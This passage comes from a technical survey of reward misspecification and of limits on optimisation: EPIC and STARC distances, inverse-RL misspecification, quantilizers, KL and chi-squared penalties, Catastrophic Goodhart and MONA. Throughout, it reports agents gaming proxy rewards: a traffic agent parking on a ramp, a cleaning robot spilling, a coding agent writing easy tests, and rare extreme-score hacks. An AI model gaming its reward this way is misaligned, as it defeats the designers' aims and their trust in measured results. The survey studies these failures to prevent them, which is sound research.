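The guarantee also requires a cap on the learned reward. Suppose the base policy gives one worthless answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it at 20. This adds only 0.00002 to the test error. At w = 1, however, the answer's probability is multiplied by exp(20), or about 485 million, before normalisation. If the other learned rewards are between 0 and 1, the worthless answer ends up with more than 99% of the probability.

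*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for best-of-n sampling that grows with the reward model's largest error. A softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, can reduce the damage from a weak reward model.

The designer can also collect new data where the optimised policy goes, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do to repair a proxy. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that their method's total regret over all rounds is within a constant factor of the regret of a method that searches for the most informative pair of policies. The proof assumes that the pair they use, the optimised policy and the reference policy, is nearly as informative, and that both policies could still be optimal given the data so far.

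### EPIC

Test error can also make a good reward look bad. Adding a large potential-based bonus changes almost every value of a reward function but does not change how it ranks policies. A useful distance between rewards should not be affected by such changes.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step standardises each reward for moving from s to s′ with action a:

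C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If a bonus adds γΦ(s′) to the first term, it subtracts the same amount from the second, and the Φ(s) parts also cancel. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

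√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating the distance exactly requires the reward of every transition, so in large environments researchers must estimate it from samples.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of maximising one reward when the other is true is at most

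16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1−γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. Suppose rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, ‖R‖₂ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the agent can lose at most 100. At K = 10, the bound improves on that limit only if the correlation is above 0.9996. With uniform coverage of 10 states and 4 actions, K can reach 400, and the correlation must then be above 0.9999998.

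Coverage matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues trained agents to steer a point around a wall to a goal. They compared several learned rewards with one they designed to mislead, called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured EPIC distances from the true reward on data from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two:

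| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

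On random or expert data, Mirage looks better than every learned reward, but it trains the worst policy in the table. These data miss the problem because random movement rarely reaches the distant spot and the expert has no reason to go there. Data from a mixture of the two policies do reveal it, because the mixture gets around the wall and then wanders.

The reward learned from demonstrations failed in another way. The policy that the method trains alongside the reward did well, with a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward had a return of −27.3. The reward was apparently reasonable along the first policy's route but not elsewhere, much like the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues.

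### STARC

The EPIC distance between two rewards can be small because they agree on outcomes the agent can't influence, even if they disagree on everything it can. Suppose a coin is flipped after every action, and the true reward is 100 for heads and −100 for tails, plus 1 if the agent helps or minus 1 if it harms. The proxy has the same coin rewards but adds 1 for harm and subtracts 1 for help. If both actions and both coin results are equally common, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the policy that maximises the proxy always chooses harm, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

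*STARC* removes the coin first. One version calculates the following for each state and action, using the values V of some fixed policy, such as a random one:

c(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s)

The average covers the next states that the action actually leads to. This removes potential-based bonuses and any shift of reward between outcomes. STARC then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two. In the coin example, only the payments for help and harm remain. They are exactly opposite, so the distance, once halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1, is 1.

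Whenever the proxy prefers policy π₂ to policy π₁, the loss in true return satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × (STARC distance)

where U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that at any distance above zero, some switch that the proxy approves loses at least a fixed fraction of that distance, relative to the same range. EPIC gives neither bound. Its own bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, which the coin can inflate, instead of with what the agent can gain or lose.

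The constant U can be large, however. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, where the proxy overrates one worthless action, the STARC distance is only 0.035 but the loss is the whole range, so U must be at least 28. STARC distances are closely related to the projected angle of Karwowski and colleagues, so they share its weakness in large environments. The lower bound doesn't imply that training will ever make the harmful switch.

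*STARC* compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the equivalent version of STARC. In a continuous task with a robot arm, estimates from samples ranked five rewards correctly but wrongly put equivalent rewards 0.90 apart, on a scale where the opposite reward scored 1.71.

STARC also has to use the transitions of one particular environment. EPIC doesn't, so its bound can cover untested environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could give a lower bound on regret across all environments, because in some, actions make no difference and regret is always zero.

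Both measures require the true reward, which a designer normally has only in a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without it, a designer could compare the rewards learned by different methods and trust those in a large cluster more than an outlier. This helps only if the methods don't make the same mistakes.

### When the person is not as assumed

Everything above about demonstrations takes the behaviour model as correct. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless with unlimited data:

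| Assumed behaviour | Errors that preserve the best policy | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row is encouraging for a planner that finds the exact optimum, but training that stops short of the optimum could still lower the true return. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, which doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula for any β. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers values of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, up to a constant. The first action still ranks highest. But tossing a coin between the first and third has a higher average inferred value than always taking the second (0.46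 against 0.41), although its true average value is much lower (5 against 9).

A wrong β only rescales the reward, but errors in the assumed discount factor or transitions are more serious. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* showed that, however small these errors are, the learned reward can be roughly at right angles to the true one or worse. The paper followed up their 2022 work, in which they had presumed that nearly correct values would give a nearly correct reward.

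Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or take a detour through another state. The detour gives a reward of 1 on entry and 0 on exit. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the algorithm assumes 0.89. The person's choices show only that the whole detour is worth 1, so the algorithm accepts any entry reward a and exit reward b with a + 0.89b = 1. The true pair (1, 0) fits, but so does (179, −200). A planner that used the second pair with the person's discount factor of 0.9 would value the detour at 179 − 180 = −1 and avoid it.

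A wrong assumption about transitions causes the same problem. In an example from the follow-up paper, a person moves around a slippery grid where trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. If an algorithm wrongly assumes that the floor is firm, it considers only the straight moves, for which the two functions give opposite rewards.

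These are worst cases, and the ones with tiny errors require enormous rewards. If the discount error in the detour example were 0.005, the exit reward would have to be −400 to have the same effect. If the algorithm restricted exit rewards to between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 could change the detour's value by at most 0.1. An algorithm that is biased towards small rewards would probably return something close to the true pair. Skalse and Abate recognise that ruling out some rewards in advance can help, but the designer then has to be sure that the true reward isn't among them.

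Under the Boltzmann model, the error in the discount factor also cancels if the planner uses the same wrong value. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 in the same environment will take the person's best action in every state, because the algorithm chose the reward to explain those actions. The error causes harm when the designer later corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in another environment, and such reuse is usually the reason for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour.

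The follow-up paper also considers small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between two actions, one of which is worth 0.001 more than the other. They pick the better one 50.025% of the time, so it would take about 16 million choices to be fairly confident which it is. A wrong guess reverses the ranking of the two actions. This is the largest possible error under STARC, which ignores the scale of rewards, but taking the worse action loses the person only 0.001. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't remove the problem, since a large potential-based bonus can account for nearly all of that size.

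### Better models of people

Real people depart from all three models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate changes with the delay. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from ordinary statistical error. Under the wrong model, better estimation can still recover a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. Learning from comparisons has the same weakness. For example, people may judge a clip by where it leads, and the algorithm then learns value as if it were reward.

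Skalse and Abate report an earlier experimental study in which the error in the learned reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more realistic. Learning the behaviour model and the reward together from the same data is harder. Skalse and Abate also describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because it always allows degenerate answers.

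*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks where the reward is already known to learn how behaviour maps to rewards, then applies that mapping to new behaviour. It doesn't need to assume how people choose, but it does assume that they behave similarly on the new tasks.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a more favourable theoretical result. It assumes that a reward close to the expert's true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment under consideration. Under that assumption, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. A small mismatch in β satisfies the assumption because it only rescales the reward, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. The result doesn't cover perfectly deterministic experts. It also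 leaves open the case of a wrong discount factor, because the reward that would explain the expert's behaviour may then differ between environments.

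## Which limits on optimisation protect the true return?

A designer who can't make a reward accurate enough to maximise can still limit how hard the agent maximises it. Early stopping does this by ending training at a chosen point. Most other limits keep the agent near a base policy that the designer trusts, and they differ mainly in how they measure distance from it.

### Choosing at random from the top

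Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a simple limit on optimisation in 2015, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and sorts them by proxy score. It then draws at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of the person's behaviour. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

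No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) some harm that the proxy leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If a human trader causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, and a crash does 1,000 units of harm, the trader's expected harm is 0.1 per attempt. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 1, and one with q = 0.01 at most 10. A maximiser might cause a crash every time, for an expected harm of 1,000.

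The designer has to weigh this harm against the gain in proxy score. Suppose base scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the base distribution's expected hidden harm is 0.1 on the same scale:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
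| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

Keeping roughly the top fifth gives the best guarantee. To find that fraction, the designer needs an upper limit on the hidden harm from the base distribution.

Among all rules that never multiply an action's probability by more than 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score, because it gives the largest allowed probability to the best-scoring actions and none to the rest. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since picking the best of n draws makes any action at most n times as likely. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.54, and a quantilizer with the same cap averages 1.75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that larger n increasingly favours robot actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic.

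### What a quantilizer needs

The guarantee assumes that the proxy can overrate actions but never underrate them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how the guarantee weakens when the proxy can do both. In this analysis, the true value is the proxy score plus a hidden part that averages at least −k over the person's behaviour. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If the hidden part can be as high as c, this lower bound falls by a further c(1−q)/q, which is 9 for c = 1 and q = 0.1.

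The guarantee weakens because a person's good actions can offset their bad ones in the average. Suppose a nurse sometimes makes serious mistakes but also prevents many problems that the proxy doesn't record. Copying only the top-scoring shifts might keep the mistakes and lose the prevention. If the unrecorded part of the true return has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full maximisation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two has a weaker one.

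Carey also tested quantilizers on three games by training networks to imitate the top-scoring share of recorded human play. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

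Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But only the most selective Hopper quantilizer, which used the top 1% of 3,835 runs, did substantially better than imitating all the human play. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, but it had just 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four recordings. A network trained on so few examples may not copy them well.

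If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, which makes the guarantee worthless. Quantilizing complete policies instead keeps the factor at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for Markov decision processes with an unknown penalty in the reward. It shows that the resulting policy doesn't need to remember the past, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

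A quantilizer cannot use a good plan that the base distribution would never produce, and it rarely uses the best plans that the distribution would produce. In return, it rarely does anything bizarre. MIRI notes that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximiser to achieve it. A quantilizer would build one at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would.

### Hacking as falling below the base policy

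Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the agent with a base policy, but use the comparison to define reward hacking. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. An agent that optimises such a proxy is reward hacking if its true return is below the base policy's.

This definition is narrower than that of a hackable pair, which counts any reversal between two policies. It excludes reversals that leave the agent with a higher true return than the base policy, and rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. The traffic task fits the definition well, because average speed is correlated with short commutes among ordinary human drivers but not for the agent that parks on the ramp.

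However, the definition excludes the textbook cleaning robot. Its proxy reward is positive only when it cleans and its true reward only when it rests, so the two are never positive at the same step and can't be positively correlated under any base policy. The robot must clean once before it can rest in a clean room, but correlation at each step doesn't account for an action's effect on later rewards.

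### How much true return a correlated proxy guarantees

The advantage of the definition is that it leads to a bound on the true return. Measure each reward as a number of standard deviations above its average under the base policy, and call the results Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated part W:

Ẑ = rZ + √(1−r²) W

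Under the base policy, W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging both sides over the states and actions of a new policy gives

proxy gain = r × (true gain) + √(1−r²) × (average of W)

A high average of W would make the proxy look good without improving the true return. To see how high it can be, let μ and μ₀ be the occupancies of the new and base policies, scaled to sum to one. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the ratio μ/μ₀ under the base policy:

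χ² = Σ μ₀(s,a) × [μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1]²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of W under the new policy is at most √χ². Substituting this into the previous equation gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1−r²)χ²)] / r

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this bound. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a policy with χ² = 1 has a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At χ² = 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees that the true return improves.

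By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². A policy is therefore certain to improve on the base policy only if its proxy gain is more than √(1−r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 60% for r = 0.8, 87% for r = 0.5 and 95% for r = 0.3. With a weak proxy, improvement is guaranteed only if nearly all of the change in the agent's behaviour directly raises the proxy.

Even a very strong correlation may not guarantee that a proxy gain improves the true return. In the earlier example, a coin adds or subtracts 100 and the proxy rewards harm instead of help. If the base policy chooses evenly between help and harm, the correlation is 0.9998. Switching entirely to harm has χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.01 standard deviations, but at this correlation only a gain of more than 0.02 would guarantee an improvement. The bound allows a true loss of 0.01 standard deviations, and the agent loses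 exactly that much. This is the most it could lose, and the fraction is small because the coin makes the standard deviation so large.

To use the bound, the designer needs the correlation r. People could estimate it by scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is easier than scoring everything an optimised agent might do. The agent also can't do anything the base policy never does, because that would make χ² infinite. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where the bound guarantees no improvement for any policy, even though some policy does better than the base policy on both rewards without doing anything new.

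### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The bound suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead, and they compare the probabilities of actions in each state rather than how often each state occurs.

Small changes in action probabilities can cause large changes in how much time an agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, and the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. At γ = 0.99, the base policy spends about 50% of its discounted time in the good state. A policy with a 2% chance spends only 34% there, although the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in that state is only 0.004. If both chances shrink in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, the divergence vanishes, but the share of time in the good state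 still drops from about a half to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to guarantee a true return at least as high as the base policy's.

Their experiments compared the penalties on five tasks. Four were the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used, with health again as the true reward for glucose. The fifth was a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the truth. To estimate the ratio μ/μ₀, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

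| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained | 8.54 |

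Without a penalty, the agent's true return was far below the base policy's on every task. The χ² penalty on occupancy prevented this on every task and gave a higher true return than the KL penalty on actions. The difference was largest on the glucose task, where giving slightly less insulin each time eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The χ² penalty limited improvement much more in some tasks than in others. The agent trained with it achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are likely to overstate what a designer would achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the strength of each penalty that gave the best true reward, and a designer usually can't measure the true reward. However, they found that penalties on occupancy worked over a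 wider range of strengths.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for the chatbot, because it makes only one decision per prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter once language models train on long conversations or use tools.

### Rare but enormous scores

The KL penalty has another weakness, even when it is applied to occupancy instead of actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, policies exist with both an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

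The policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is p = t^−2.5, and the new policy raises this chance to α. For small p and α, the KL divergence is roughly α log(α/p), while χ² is roughly α²/p. Choosing α = 6/t raises the average score by about 10 whatever t is:

| Score threshold t | Chance of exceeding it (α) | KL divergence | χ² |
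|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.067 | 1,100 |
| 1 million | 0.0006% | 0.00013 | 36,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000006% | 0.0000002 | 1.1 million |

The KL divergence approaches zero because the logarithm grows more slowly than α shrinks, but the χ² divergence grows because it divides by p itself. If the scores have a finite variance, the average can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. The standard deviation is 1.49, so a rise of 10 requires a χ² divergence of at least 45, however the agent achieves it. If the variance were infinite, for example with p = t^−1.5, the χ² divergence would also approach zero. A quantilizer's cap rules out such policies without any assumption about the variance, because even at t = 1,000 they make the answers above the threshold about 190,000 times as likely.

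"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing useful, though it may do little harm. If true values lie between 0 and 1, changing 0.6% of answers can lower the average by at most 0.006. Meanwhile, the designer sees an excellent proxy return and a reassuringly small divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't prove that training will find such a policy. It argues that if developers cap the divergence at a fixed level, an agent can raise its score most efficiently by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers drop.

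If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the average true value grow without limit. A designer can also rule out a heavy-tailed reward by capping it.

The researchers also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed, so their tail was light. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens also had a light tail.

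Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the paper also reports a search for strings that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A chatbot that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, it could always choose from the top one in 600,000 of its ordinary answers. This is good evidence that rare, extreme strings weren't an efficient way to exploit that model. The evidence doesn't cover other reward models, and a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors. The paper also notes that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

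### Planning for the worst reward with a given correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound leaves some room for improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They calculate the lowest true gain that any of these rewards would give a policy, then train the agent to make that lowest gain as high as possible. In standard deviations, the lowest gain is

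r × (proxy gain) − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The subtraction under the last root is the improvement. Part of the change in occupancy produces the proxy gain, so only the rest can count against the designer. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound lets the whole change count. For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two compare as follows:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
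| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both reach zero at the same χ², which is the squared proxy gain divided by 1 − r². They therefore identify the same policies as certain to beat the base policy, but the new method can choose a better one from among them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five kinds of task. Its worst-case returns were better than the earlier method's, and its true returns were similar. Some of the earlier method's weakness came from its second network, which had too little training to detect when the agent was doing things the base policy never did. Training that network more improved the earlier method. Learning accurate ratios takes a lot of data. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen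 times as much data.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This excludes implausible rewards, and the worst-case weights show the designer which feature the agent is most likely to sacrifice. But the designer has to list the right features. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the agents on features that were missing during training, the second version did worse, while the first hardly changed.

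Both versions need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure doesn't measure the actual correlation, and if that is lower than the chosen value, the true return can fall below the calculated worst case. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case improves as r rises, so a designer who is unsure can choose a lower value and accept a more cautious agent. The reported worst cases also leave out runs that reached states the base policy never visits, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

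In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) has the agent discount rewards where several value networks disagree with one another or where human annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in experiments with simulated annotators. The method assumes that large reward errors show up as disagreement, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the networks and annotators share.

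### What a KL penalty can guarantee

A KL penalty does have a useful guarantee when the reward's errors are small everywhere. Consider a single choice among answers, where the agent maximises reward minus w times the KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the learned reward is never more than ζ from the true one. On the true reward minus the same penalty, the agent's policy then comes within

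ζ²/(2w)

of the best possible. With ζ = 0.1 and w = 1, this is 0.005. Without a penalty, an agent that maximises the learned reward can lose up to 2ζ = 0.2 in true reward. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, and near the top of a smooth hill a small step in the wrong direction costs very little. However, the comparison is with the best policy that also pays the penalty. It doesn't count the true reward that the designer gives up by having a penalty at all.

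*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to an agent that learns from experience. The agent observes the true reward with noise, but the reward functions it can represent are too simple to match it exactly. Its average loss per round is at most of order ζ²/w, plus a term due to learning that shrinks over time.

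For tasks with H steps, the corresponding figure per episode is of order H³ζ²/w, where ζ is now the error in fitting the Bellman equation's targets. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ζ = 0.01 and w = 1 this is 0.1 for a ten-step task, where the highest possible return is 10. For a hundred-step task it is 100, which is the highest possible return, so the guarantee is uninformative. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce the dependence on H.

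Hong and colleagues' algorithm takes ζ as an input, although they describe how to try several values when it is unknown. The error must also be small for every state and action, including those the base policy almost never visits, and this requirement is harder to meet. They acknowledge that KL penalties can fail when reward errors have heavy tails.

### Limiting foresight

A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent optimises, without keeping it near a base policy. A short horizon kept the cleaning robot from spilling when the penalty was 0.5. It also limits the damage from a wrong world model. But an agent with a short horizon normally can't choose actions whose benefits take several steps to arrive.

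*MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gets the foresight from an overseer instead. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives its immediate reward.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects, and adds this estimate as an approval reward.
3. Training adjusts the action to maximise the sum of the two, and ignores all later rewards.

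The overseer has to judge the action itself and not how the episode turned out. Otherwise later rewards would influence earlier actions after all.

The cleaning robot shows why the third step matters. Suppose the proxy pays 1 for each act of cleaning, and the overseer knows the true values of the rooms at γ = 0.9, which are 10 for clean and 9 for dirty. The approval for an action is 0.9 times the value of the next room minus the value of the current one:

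| | Clean in D | Wait in D | Rest in C | Spill in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Total | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |

In this example, approval protects the true return only because the robot is myopic. A robot that maximises only the total for its current action cleans in D and rests in C, which is the best policy for the true reward. A robot that maximises the discounted sum of the same totals prefers cleaning and spilling forever, which earns −3.74, to cleaning once and resting, which earns −8. The approvals are a potential-based bonus, so they cancel over many steps and leave the flawed proxy's ranking of policies unchanged.

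The same method could apply to a coding agent that writes its own tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training over both steps rewards easy tests, because they make the second step easier. Under *MONA*, the reward for the first step would depend only on whether the overseer thinks the tests are useful. *MONA* also argues that such an agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies, since a step earns no extra approval if the overseer can't see its purpose.

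The overseer needs to know which situations are better than others, but not always by how much. The robot rests in C as long as the overseer values a clean room above a dirty one. More generally, if the immediate reward is correct, the agent acts greedily on the overseer's value estimates, so Singh and Yee's bound limits how much return the agent can lose through errors in those estimates.

A MONA agent performs worse when its overseer can't see far enough ahead. If cleaning lowers a robot's immediate reward and the overseer gives no credit for a clean room, a robot trained with MONA will never clean. An ordinary agent could learn from experience that cleaning leads to more reward later, but a MONA agent can't learn a plan whose early steps the overseer doesn't value.

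The method also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. A robot that can push dirt under a rug in a single action may earn both the cleaning reward and the overseer's approval. *MONA* accepts this trade-off on the view that single-step hacking is easier to address than multi-step hacking. That view is plausible when the overseer can inspect each action closely, but less so as actions grow larger, such as when one action is an entire program.
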